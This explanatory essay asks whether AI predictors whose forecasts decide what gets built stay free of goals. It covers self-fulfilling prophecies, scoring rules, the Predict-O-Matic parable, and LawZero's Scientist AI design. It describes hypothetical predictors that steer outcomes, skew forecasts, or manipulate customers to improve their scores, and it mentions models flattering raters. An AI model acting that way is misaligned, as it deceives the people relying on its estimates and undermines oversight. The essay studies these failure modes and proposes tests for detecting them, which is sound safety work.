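# Whether an AI predictor stays free of goals when its answers decide what gets built

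## What it means for a prediction to decide what gets built

An AI predictor takes a question and returns a probability. It has no other output, so it cannot send messages, run programs or spend money. Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building predictors instead of AI agents, which plan and act on their own. Much of the behaviour that worries these researchers, such as deceiving developers or resisting shutdown, helps an agent achieve a goal, and a system that only answers questions might never have one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out Scientist AI, a research programme along these lines. They foresaw such a system helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build smarter AI more safely.

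Suppose a company has designed a new AI system and asks a predictor how likely the system is to do serious harm in its first year. The company will build it only if the answer is below one in a thousand. The predictor is then a gatekeeper, meaning its estimate decides whether a proposed action or system goes ahead. The company can also use the predictor's answers as a training signal, a number used to adjust another system. It might have an AI agent draft thousands of plans, ask the predictor to rate the risk of each, and train the agent to write more plans like those rated low-risk. The predictor's answers then affect what the agent proposes as well as what the company approves.

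When people build, block or train things because of a prediction, the prediction becomes one of the causes of what it describes. A predictor can then be accurate either by estimating the world well or by giving answers that push the world towards a state in which those answers score well. The safety of the whole idea depends on whether a predictor trained for accuracy will keep to honest estimation.

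### Predictions that change their own subject

A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the chance of the event predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two everyday examples. A video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. Machine learning uses the term broadly, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) applies it to any shift in the data that results from putting a model into use. A gatekeeper, whose predictions decide what gets built, raises a narrower case that *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) studies as outcome performativity, where the outcome depends causally on both the facts of the case and the prediction made about it.

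Social scientists argued about this long before machine learning existed. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the argument, any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. Karl Popper, who called a prediction's influence on its own subject the "Oedipus effect", shared the doubt about social prediction. His best-known impossibility claim is the broader one that the future course of human history is unpredictable "for strictly logical reasons" (*The Poverty of Historicism*, 1957, quoted in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*).

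The sociologist Robert Merton gave self-fulfilling prophecies their name. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) told a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the following day the bank is insolvent. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. Merton used the term only for beliefs that start out false and become true because people act on them. In a footnote, he called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy". Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes a stock example of this opposite case from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat, the growers believe it and plant something else, and the glut never arrives.

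### When a public forecast can still be right

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in his work on election forecasts, replied formally to Morgenstern in 1954. They separated private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction can alter events and still come true.

The reaction function, written f(p), gives the real chance of an event once someone has announced the probability p. A fixed point is an announced probability that is still right after the announcement, so that f(p) = p. For a single probability, a fixed point always exists if f is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. Since f(p) lies between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is zero or above at p = 0 and zero or below at p = 1. Because f is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to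 1. On a graph, this means that an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side must touch the diagonal that runs up from the bottom left corner.

Critics have mostly disputed the assumptions rather than the logic. Harel lists three: the quantity has upper and lower limits, the reaction is continuous, and a forecaster could define the reaction at all. Continuity fails in small elections, because in a town of ten voters a candidate's share can take only eleven values. It also fails for prices if shoppers will pay $39.99 but not $40. People sometimes respond to a forecast by inventing something, as when an engineer who hears that an asteroid will strike the Earth designs a way to deflect it. Harel argues that no forecaster could have defined such a reaction beforehand. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, reached a related negative result for whole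 economies under uncertainty: a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

How much of this applies to an AI predictor depends on what people ask it. The objection about ten voters is much weaker when people ask for a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Jumps in people's reactions are still a serious problem, because a gatekeeper's cut-off is a deliberate jump.

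Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees at least one correct public forecast but doesn't limit how many there are. The curve can cross the diagonal three times, and each crossing is a correct forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a start-up for which 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be self-fulfilling forecasts of success. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which of them a predictor should give.

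### A project that a forecast can sink

A simpler case, with only one fixed point, is enough to bring out most of the disagreements about predictors. A project needs money from outside backers. If nobody publishes a forecast, its chance of failure is 0.2. If a trusted predictor publishes a probability of failure p, some backers withdraw, more of them the higher the number, and the chance of failure becomes

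f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

| Published probability of failure | Real chance of failure afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.28 | 0.312 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 |

The estimate of 0.2 is accurate only if it stays private, because publishing it raises the real chance of failure to 0.28. Publishing a corrected forecast of 0.28 raises the chance again, to 0.312. Each correction closes 60 per cent of the remaining gap, and the forecasts converge on the fixed point, where p = 0.2 + 0.4p, which gives p = 1/3. If the predictor publishes 1/3 for a large number of such projects, about a third of them will fail, matching its forecast.

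That record has a price. Out of 300 projects of this kind, 60 would have failed in silence, and 100 fail once the correct forecast is public. The forecast is accurate and it has also sunk 40 projects. (For a dangerous AI system the sign may well be the other way round. Developers who read a high estimate of harm may repair the fault, and the estimate then lowers the risk it describes.)

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find the fixed point, the forecaster also has to know the reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. In the project example, suppose the backers react half as strongly as the predictor assumes. The reaction function is then 0.2 + 0.2p, the fixed point is 0.25, and a published forecast of 1/3 is wrong.

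A gatekeeping rule can remove the fixed point. Suppose a regulator forbids every project with a published failure probability of 0.3 or more, and counts a project that nobody builds as one that does not fail. Any answer below 0.3 lets the project go ahead, and the real chance of failure is then higher than the answer. Any answer of 0.3 or above stops the project, and the real chance drops to zero, so no answer is correct. With a cut-off of 0.4, the fixed point of 1/3 is below the cut-off and is correct again. The regulator could instead ask how likely the project would be to fail if someone built it, but then nobody observes how the forbidden projects would have turned out.

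Even without a cut-off, different predictor designs will give different estimates of how likely this project is to fail. Some will give 0.2, some 1/3, and at least one will give some other number.

### Why honest scoring loses its guarantee

One source of the difference is the way developers grade predictors. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, charges a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event occurs and p² if it does not. Suppose the real chance is q. Then the expected penalty for stating p is

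q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The rest is smallest when p = q. A scoring rule is proper if, as here, a forecaster whose prediction has no effect on the event gets the best expected score by being honest. The logarithmic score, which machine-learning engineers call cross-entropy and use widely, is also proper.

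The argument requires that the event's probability, q, not depend on the forecast, p. In the project example q is f(p), so the predictor's forecast affects both terms of the expected penalty. The predictor could lower that penalty by giving a better estimate or by making the event easier to predict. The algebra therefore no longer ensures that the best estimate gets the best score.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same distinction for machine-learning models in general. A model's error after release equals its error on the world as it was before, plus the change in that error caused by the release. They call it learning when a model does well under existing conditions, and steering when its release shifts conditions to ones that allow a lower error. They are mainly concerned with digital platforms that push customers towards habits that suit the company's interests, so the company largely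 does the steering. For an AI predictor, it is more useful to define steering slightly differently, as giving an answer for its effect on the world rather than because it is the best estimate. That effect could be a more predictable world or something else entirely.

### Effects, choices and arrangements

People who argue about goal-free predictors often conflate three questions: whether a prediction has effects, whether the predictor chooses it because of those effects, and whether the whole system of predictor, code and people pursues a goal.

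A predictor's effects on the world are, by themselves, poor evidence that it has goals. A traffic service that only averages the speeds of phones on a road will still shift traffic from one street to another. Heitzig goes further and argues that influence is the reason for having a predictor, since people consult one to be informed, and therefore influenced, by its answer. A predictor used as a gatekeeper would be of little use if its verdicts changed nothing.

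Bengio and colleagues define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. A system whose only output is a probability would exercise agency by choosing outputs because of the outcomes they will bring about. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that an honest predictor may model deception in others and forecast the effects of its own answers without choosing those answers to produce a result. The project example partly supports this distinction, because a predictor has to know that the backers will withdraw before it can arrive at 1/3. But a predictor that steers outcomes would need only the same knowledge. It could publish 0 to hold the chance of failure down to 0.2, or 1 to raise it to 0.6.

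Agency in this sense comes in degrees. A predictor that lowers an estimate from 0.33 to 0.30 to keep one project from being cancelled has a little agency, but far less than one that coordinates thousands of answers over several years towards a single end. An observer cannot detect agency from one answer, since a predictor might return 1/3 because that is the best estimate or because it suits some other purpose.

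The arrangement around the predictor can have a goal even if the predictor has none. Suppose a firm asks an honest predictor how much profit each of ten thousand plans is likely to make, then carries out the most promising one. The whole system pursues profit, perhaps ruthlessly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that their guarantees about the predictor do not prevent people from using it as part of an agentic system. Their own design puts any agency it needs in a scaffold, which is ordinary, inspectable code that controls which questions the predictor is asked and which answers are released. A predictor with goals can also undermine a cautious firm with well-written code. The firm could block every plan the predictor rates as dangerous and still build something terrible if the predictor gives low danger ratings to the plans whose results it favours.

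Most of the dispute is about the choice of answer, on which there are four main views. One is that a predictor that people consult will learn to steer outcomes, because steering improves its score. Another, which underlies the Scientist AI proposal, is that the right training can leave a predictor with no preference about outcomes, however well it foresees them. Some researchers would change the reward so that a predictor able to steer gains nothing by it. Others would remove the opportunity to steer, either by asking about a world in which nobody acts on the answer or by fixing in advance a rule for choosing among several correct answers.

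## The case that a consulted predictor will learn to steer

People who expect steering begin with the predictor's score. In the example of the project that needs outside backers, publishing a failure probability of p makes the real chance of failure 0.2 + 0.4p. The quadratic rule then gives an expected penalty of

(0.2 + 0.4p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.4p)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p².

The only correct public forecast, 1/3, has an average penalty of about 0.222. Publishing 0 has the lowest average penalty available, 0.2, but it is false because a fifth of such projects fail even when the forecast is 0. The penalty is lower because a forecast of 0 keeps more backers on board, and a project with a one-in-five chance of failing is easier to predict than one with a one-in-three chance. A training process that searched thoroughly for low penalties would end with a predictor that always publishes 0, even though its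 developers asked only for accuracy.

### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

The best-known version of this worry is a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), by Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the story, a start-up is building a machine to predict whatever its customers ask about, from the weather to politics. The machine draws on data from many fields and keeps itself up to date. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the machine so that its answer would have been closer.

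An intern points out that once everybody consults the machine, its answers will shape events. For example, share prices will rise when it forecasts a rise. Several different forecasts might each come true if published, so there must be some way to choose which one customers get. The founder refuses to build in any values, fearing that customers would see the machine as a manipulator, and decides that it will give whichever answer minimises expected error. This rule favours more predictable futures, even though it sounds neutral, and the intern doubts that the most predictable future is a pleasant one.

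The intern then gives an engineer an everyday example. A customer asks which groceries the household will use next week and shops from the answer. The household eats what the customer bought, so the forecast looks excellent. A machine can reduce its error by fitting its forecast to the data or by influencing future data to match. The engineer objects that optimisation is not a person trying to accomplish something, and that the algorithm only corrects mistakes. The intern answers that the corrections still produce a strategy for answering questions, which might include manipulating customers.

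Demski has said that he doesn't stand confidently behind any of the characters, and that he meant the ending partly to show that none of them had got it right. But the intern is right that accuracy can leave several answers open, as Heitzig's start-up with three self-fulfilling forecasts shows. The founder's rule does worse than the founder realises, because it selects 0 in the case of the project and its backers and so doesn't even keep the machine honest.

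An economist in the story compares the training to a company that auctions off control of itself one day at a time. A bidder who plans to lose money today and earn more tomorrow will be outbid by someone who can make more today. Similarly, training that grades each answer separately should weed out a predictor that accepts a worse score now to make later questions easier. Researchers call a system myopic if it pursues nothing beyond the current question. This is a good argument against long schemes, but it doesn't rule out steering within a single question, which is all that publishing 0 requires.

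The economist later switches to prediction markets, in which traders bet on events. These raise a worse problem, because a trader who can cause a surprise can bet on it first. (Traders on the political betting site PredictIt have put out fake polls to fool one another.) If parts of a predictor competed for influence in a similar way, a part that could surprise its rivals would gain influence. Demski has called this part of the story rather loose. He has also called the engineer's suggestion that the machine might maximise its own prediction error a speculative conjecture. The main argument doesn't depend on either.

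### Two kinds of learning from the same outcome

A mathematician in the story states the engineer's objection more precisely. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for results, and training strengthens whatever raised the reward. The Predict-O-Matic's training instead compares each answer with what happened and moves the answer closer to it.

In the project example, a learner that seeks score ends up steering and a learner that matches outcomes does not, even though the scoring rule and the backers are the same. The outcome-matching learner treats q, the real chance of failure, as given, so the slope of its expected penalty is 2(p − q). Training pushes p towards q, q moves in response, and the process comes to rest only where p = q, at 1/3. The score-seeking learner also gets credit for the effect of p on q. Its expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.2p², which has slope 0.4p. This slope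 is still positive at 1/3, so training continues past the correct forecast and lowers p to 0.

The intern's conclusion does not follow from the scoring rule alone, because it also depends on how the predictor is trained. Ordinary training on recorded data adjusts the predictor to match the recorded outcomes. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whatever raises the score, and developers select for the same thing whenever they release several versions of a predictor and keep the one that did best.

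The mathematician warns that a predictor that learns to match outcomes may never settle on an answer. Suppose the regulator stops every project with a published failure probability of 0.3 or more, and the predictor always publishes the probability that its last answer brought about. Starting from 0, its next answers are 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312. The last of these stops the project, which brings the real probability down to 0, and the cycle begins again. Every forecast the regulator receives is wrong, even though nobody has manipulated anyone.

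### A predictor inside its own model

A more basic argument for expecting trouble concerns what a good predictor has to know. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can observe only through the screen and affect only through the controller, so he can think about the game without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, so she has to model her own choices too. Most theories of rational agents describe agents like Alexei. The leading example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment, none of which contains AIXI itself.

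A predictor seems separate from the world it predicts as long as nobody acts on its answers. Once people do, its answers become part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road when the construction team will see the map and intends to prove it wrong. No definite map can be accurate, because "different maps create different worlds". If developers want a predictor to be accurate about public questions, it must therefore model its own output and how people will react to it.

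This removes one simple safety argument, that a predictor is harmless because it only models the world and never touches it. It is less clear what else follows. Demski and Garrabrant themselves stress that an agent smaller than its world cannot hold a complete model of that world or of itself, so a real predictor will have a partial self-model at best. A self-model also doesn't give the predictor a motive, so something else has to make it favour one outcome, or the score that comes with that outcome.

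Detailed self-knowledge can even make choosing harder. Suppose an agent compares its options by the probability of each outcome given each action. The probability of outcome B given action A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain it won't take A, this is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent can't evaluate A. To steer, a predictor needs to know what would happen if it gave a different answer, and it can't get that from a forecast of its own answer, however accurate.

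In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have since worked out the mathematics of an idealised agent that includes itself in its predictions. The agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about whole universes, each containing the agent, and predicts its own next action as well as its next observation. If it initially gives any positive weight to the true universe, which game theorists call a grain of truth, its predictions converge on the true probabilities, even while other agents in that universe are learning and changing. A small starting weight on the truth, w, adds little prediction loss, because the total extra loss depends on the logarithm of 1/w. Under the logarithmic score, a weight of one in a thousand adds at most about ten bits over the agent's whole life, the same as the loss from guessing ten coin tosses.

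The grain of truth condition requires each agent's hypotheses to include the other's actual behaviour, which is hard to achieve when agents model one another. Widening one agent's hypotheses to meet this condition changes how that agent behaves. The other agent's hypotheses may then no longer include that behaviour, and widening them can restart the problem. One known solution is a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about machines that use the same device and randomises wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a related device exists, but their agents are incomputable and must all share one oracle. The researchers expect practical approximations to violate the grain of truth.

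In their theory, the agent's reward is a separate quantity, and the agent uses its predictions to plan for that reward. Self-prediction does not generate the reward. If even an ideal self-predictor has to get its goals from somewhere else, self-prediction alone is a weak reason to expect goals in a trained network.

The other, less comforting result is that for any deterministic way of behaving in any deterministic environment, some set of starting beliefs makes that behaviour the agent's best response. For example, an agent might take any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe, so it never departs from them and never finds out that it was wrong. Such beliefs, which Meulemans and colleagues call dogmatic, persist without anyone intending it. A gatekeeper could fall into a similar trap if it forecast disaster for every system of a certain type, because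 nobody would build one and there would be no contrary evidence.

### The dualist reply

All of this assumes that the predictor recognises itself in its own model of the world. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John Maxwell, 2019) questions that assumption. Maxwell argues that machine-learning algorithms handle data about themselves like any other data. A predictor might model a box on somebody's desk that people consult and that is usually right, without connecting that box to the calculation it is performing. Maxwell calls such a predictor a dualist, after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world. He offered the prize to the first commenter who could clearly explain what would still go wrong.

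His predictor models the world coarsely, adding detail where it matters most to the question. If the box's next answer matters most, modeling it in detail means simulating a predictor that is simulating a predictor, without end. A sensible design would stop early and use a rough summary of the box's habits instead. Suppose the summary suggests that the box will publish 0.5 for the project. The dualist predictor then concludes that some backers will withdraw, and answers 0.4. This is an honest estimate, but it is wrong because it rests on a bad guess about the predictor's own output.

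Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who believes a company's shares will stay overvalued, then realizes that publishing this forecast would make investors sell. The analyst drops the forecast and looks for one that will still be true after publication. Maxwell sees no reason why a predictor would take the extra step of searching for such a fixed point unless somebody builds it in.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple networks. A network that has to model a predictor like itself could save space by using the same machinery for that and for making predictions. Maxwell answered that a file-compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. He conceded that a predictor might be unusually easy for itself to model, but not that it would recognise itself as an entity. The exchange ended there. Even if Hubinger is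 right, shared machinery mainly improves the predictor's guess about its own answer. In the project example, that moves the forecast closer to 1/3, the correct public forecast, but does not push it on to 0.

Maxwell's disagreement with Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, turned out to be about the training procedure. Finnveden argued that training would favour a predictor that could reason about its own effects, because its predictions would come true more often. Maxwell was picturing training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, and Finnveden agreed that a predictor trained that way would probably stay a dualist. Finnveden meant a predictor that makes live forecasts and learns from what happens next. Maxwell said that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which he was not defending. Finnveden expected live training to find fixed points, but he may have understated the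 problem, because selection on score alone would take the project forecast past its fixed point to 0.

Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example needs no self-awareness. Suppose the predictor has somehow come to believe that the box on the desk always publishes whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. The box's owner asks how likely a set of digital records is to survive for a century. That depends on how much effort the owner puts into protecting them, which depends on the box's answer. The predictor works out which self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. It is the lowest one, because an owner who distrusts digital storage buys more paper. The predictor reports that number as its honest forecast, which comes true. The mistaken belief about the box has made itself correct, and the predictor behaves as if it wanted paperclips. The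 example depends entirely on that odd starting belief, and whether training could produce such goal-seeking hypotheses is a separate question.

### Fixed points that nobody looked for

Maxwell conceded more in a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), which described several ways a predictor with no sense of itself could still arrive at self-fulfilling answers.

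The most general argument begins with a system that believes some predictor, whether itself or another, is nearly always right. If the system makes forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is consistent, a draft in which the trusted predictor's forecast turns out wrong contradicts that belief, so the system corrects the forecast. In the project example, the backers then react differently, and the system keeps revising until the drafts settle at 1/3. In reply to a reader's question, Maxwell acknowledged that this was not certain to happen, since a revision that fixes one part of the story may create an inconsistency in another.

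Nested simulation can have the same effect. If a deeply nested copy of the predictor runs out of computing power and returns nothing, the copy above it forecasts a world without a published answer. The next copy up forecasts a world where people have heard that forecast, and each further layer comes one step closer to the fixed point. The same may happen if operators ask the same question repeatedly and the predictor takes account of its previous answer each time. Two predictors that receive each other's forecasts could also approach a fixed point, even if neither has a model of itself.

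When there is only one fixed point, as with the backers, all these routes lead to the correct public forecast, and it's hard to see much harm in that. Having several is a problem because the starting point, or some accident of the algorithm, then determines which future people get.

Demski had made a related point in the comments on Maxwell's first post, using the example of a person who often asks the predictor what they will do next and tends to do what it says if they can see how. The early forecasts make this person slightly more predictable. The predictor learns the new patterns, especially which of its forecasts work best as suggestions, and the person becomes more predictable still. Together they carry out an optimisation towards a fixed point, though neither is aiming for one. If the predictor learns to anticipate this process, it will skip ahead to forecasting where the process leads,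 and some of the optimisation will then happen inside the predictor.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, posted a small model of such a drift in the same thread. Each round has two possible outcomes, A and B. After a prediction of A, A happens 99 per cent of the time. After a prediction of B, B always happens. The predictor does not account for its own influence. It treats B as having a fixed chance of occurring, estimates that chance from past rounds, and predicts B at random with that probability. If it predicts B in a share s of rounds, B happens in a share 0.01 + 0.99s of them, which is higher than s whenever s is below 1. With repeated retraining, the share of B predictions therefore approaches 1. If the predictor starts by predicting B in half the rounds and its developers retrain it on each new batch of results, it predicts B about 82 per cent of the time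 after a hundred retrainings.

The result would be the same even if B were a disaster. The example is artificial, but it shows that a predictor can push steadily towards one future without a goal or a self-model. This is not steering as defined here, because the predictor never chooses an answer for the effect it will have. People who live with the results may not care much about the distinction, but it matters a good deal to a developer, because a predictor that drifts will not work around attempts to correct it.

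Demski also distinguished predictors that explicitly solve for self-fulfilling answers from those that happen to reach them. A predictor that solves for them has to choose when it finds more than one, and the choice gives it "handles" on the world. In 2023 Demski built a theory of decision-making, FixDT, on the same idea. A FixDT agent chooses among beliefs that would make themselves true, such as the belief that its arm will go up, according to how good the results would be. It has no separate list of actions. It differs from a predictor that solves for self-fulfilling answers only in the preference it uses to choose.

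### Changing the belief or changing the world

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) suggests where a motive to steer might come from. It starts from active inference, a neuroscience theory that brains work to keep their predictions and sensory input in agreement. A brain can do this by revising the prediction or by acting to change the input. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold may conclude that the room is cold or put on a jumper. On this theory, reducing prediction error is enough to explain both perception and action.

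Kulveit and colleagues argue that a large language model already has most of what the theory requires. Its outputs count as actions, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them into other software and pick up ideas from them. Some of the results return as text in later training data, which creates a feedback loop. The loop was loose when they wrote, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and most of a model's effects never reached its successor. It would tighten if developers trained new models on text that older ones had put on the web, tighten further if they fine-tuned models on conversations with users, and be tightest if they updated a model continuously from its users' responses. Successive models would also have to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another. Under these conditions, Kulveit and colleagues expect models to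 start changing the world to match their predictions, even if nobody deliberately tries to make them more like agents.

The argument is weakest in its step from reducing error to acting, and *Predictive Minds*, a conceptual paper, reports no experiment on that step. The theory itself assumes that agents have preferences. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), an active inference agent encodes both its beliefs and its preferences as probability distributions, and selects actions by inferring what it would most probably have done if its goals had been achieved. A person puts on a jumper because their expectation of warmth persists despite the evidence of cold. Training normally makes a predictor revise its expectations to fit the evidence. Closing the loop would turn such a system into an agent only if some expectation inside it resisted revision, or if training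 gave it credit for changes in the world, as with the score-seeking learner discussed earlier.

*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* extends a similar idea by defining an agent's goals as the events that its self-model treats as likely but that will happen only if the agent acts to bring them about. This definition seems too broad. For example, a predictor might expect a bank run that will happen only if it forecasts one. The definition comes close to calling the run the predictor's goal, even if the predictor would have forecast calm just as readily had the evidence favoured it. It would be better evidence of a preference if the predictor's answers changed when their consequences changed but their accuracy did not.

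### What would have to be true

The argument that a consulted predictor will learn to steer rests on four claims, and developers could check each one for a particular system.

1. **The predictor's answers change the outcomes that developers grade it on.** Developers can withhold a random share of the answers and compare what happens.

2. **Those outcomes find their way back into training.** They may come back as new data, or developers may keep whichever versions scored best after release. Training records should settle this. A predictor that learned from a fixed archive and then stopped learning does not meet the condition. One that does meet it, and whose answers affect outcomes, can already drift as Kosoy's does.

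3. **Training gives an answer credit for the outcome it causes, as well as pulling the answer towards that outcome.** Experiments on feedback from a predictor's own effects can test this directly. With simulated backers, a predictor that only matches outcomes should settle near 1/3, while one that keeps going towards 0 has learned to steer.

4. **The predictor carries the habit over to new questions.** For this it needs some internal representation of how events vary with its answers. A tester could set it an unfamiliar question with two self-fulfilling answers of equal accuracy, then swap their consequences while leaving everything else alone. If its choice follows the consequences, it is choosing answers for their effects.

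## The case that training can leave a predictor with no preference about outcomes

The Scientist AI proposal accepts that a predictor's answers will change outcomes when people consult it, and that a good predictor will foresee those changes. Its designers aim to block the next two steps in the argument that such a predictor will steer outcomes. In their design, the results of an answer never return to the training run that produced the predictor, and training never gives an answer credit for what it causes.

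According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build such a system. Bengio and colleagues had described the idea without equations earlier that year, and their 2026 paper adds definitions and proofs.

### Predicting an agent without being one

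In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio traced the unwanted goals of current language models to two stages of training. Developers first train a model to imitate text written by people with goals, and the model picks up those goals as it learns the patterns in the text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, partly to reward answers that human raters like, and raters often score flattery above the truth. Nobody writes down the resulting goals, so they are hard to find. For this reason, the Scientist AI predictor would start from a network with random weights instead of an existing language model.

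The proposal centres on the difference between predicting what agents will do or what actions will cause and choosing predictions to bring about an outcome. A predictor might forecast that a fraudster will lie to a bank, that the bank will believe the lie, and that a public warning would start a run on deposits. It can get all of this right without favouring the fraudster, the bank or the depositors.

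Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare a predictor with no preference about outcomes to the laws of physics, which make an apple fall the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but very few affordances and no goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with the logarithmic score is not, but it would be if its developers arbitrarily gave errors on one class double weight.

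The comparison with physics shows that prediction without preference is possible, but the laws of physics didn't come from training. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that neither a random network nor an ideal disinterested scientist has coherent goals. The difficulty is turning the first into the second without it acquiring goals during training.

### Keeping "someone claimed X" apart from "X"

The design begins with the training data. Web text is an unreliable record of the world but a good record of what people wrote. For example, Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun goes round the Earth, but he did write it. The developers would therefore turn every item of data into one of two kinds of record. A factual record gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. Almost everything else becomes a record that a named source made a claim, with the date and place of publication.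 Bengio and colleagues call this contextualisation. Bengio (2025) called an earlier version a "truthification pipeline" in a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

Training on these records alone would teach a predictor only what people say. To learn whether a claim is true, the predictor has to treat the claim's truth as a possible hidden cause of someone making it. Whenever the data include "someone wrote X", training therefore makes the predictor assign a probability to X itself. Other causes, such as the writer's intentions, could also explain why someone wrote X. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates the candidate causes, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. One fact can explain many claims by many people, so Bengio and colleagues expect facts to give the predictor a simpler explanation than a separate story for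 each text.

Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if somebody flooded the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, while a predictor trained on contextualised data would mainly learn more about the people making it. Likewise, when a predictor acts as a gatekeeper, a developer's report that its new system is harmless enters the data as something the developer said, and the predictor has to account for how often developers say this about systems that later do harm.

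People would ask the predictor questions in the factual form, so that it estimates whether X is true rather than what a person would say about X. This depends on the factual form keeping its ordinary meaning in areas where the data contain few confirmed facts. When a listener asked which part of the programme might prove hard, Bengio said that the meaning of the hidden variables could drift. For example, "X is true" might come to mean "a careful expert would say X". Contextualisation also deals only with goals that a predictor could pick up by imitating people. A predictor that knows the facts very well could still choose its answers for their effects, so the rest of the design has to prevent that.

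### A target that the answer cannot move

The predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts with a prior, P₀, which gives some weight to every causal model of the world that the system can express, and more to simpler models. It then takes account of a fixed dataset, D, which shifts weight towards the models that explain the data well. The posterior probability of y, given the circumstances x, is

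P_D(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

Training minimises an objective that is zero if every answer matches this posterior and positive otherwise. Each question therefore has one best answer, which the prior and the data determine before anyone releases anything.

Scoring a predictor against live outcomes lets it gain by making events easier to predict. In this design, the training objective measures only the distance between the predictor's answer and the posterior. The answer doesn't change the posterior, so the predictor gains nothing from a more predictable world.

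In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues note that if a question assumes something the data rule out completely, the posterior is 0/0, the same undefined ratio that stops an agent from evaluating an action it is certain not to take. Any answer then satisfies the objective equally well, so a predictor with a hidden goal could choose answers that influence events. They propose rejecting questions with impossible premises, and also those with extremely improbable ones, because dividing by a tiny probability makes answers unstable.

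They also wanted the predictor to keep no memory between questions, so that identical questions would get identical answers and it would have nowhere to store a plan. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from details in a question, so they suggested that questions not mention the AI itself.

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and non-strategic. An honest predictor can still be badly wrong if its posterior is based on little data or a poor prior. No one can compute the exact posterior for questions this broad, so a neural network would approximate it. The accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit.

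### Treating released answers as interventions

A fixed dataset doesn't determine the right prediction for a project that the prediction itself will affect. The design separates the predictor's estimate from the answer released to people. The released answer is another variable, and it comes later than everything in the dataset. The predictor can therefore estimate, for example, how likely failure is if the system releases an answer of 0.5.

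Such a question concerns an intervention, written do(release = 0.5), in which something sets the released number from outside. An investor who instead observes that a trusted predictor has published 0.5 for a project has reason to worry that other backers will withdraw and that the predictor may have found a fault in the project. If somebody simply sets the number to 0.5, only the first worry remains. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that setting a released answer change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past, because otherwise the answer would count as evidence for itself.

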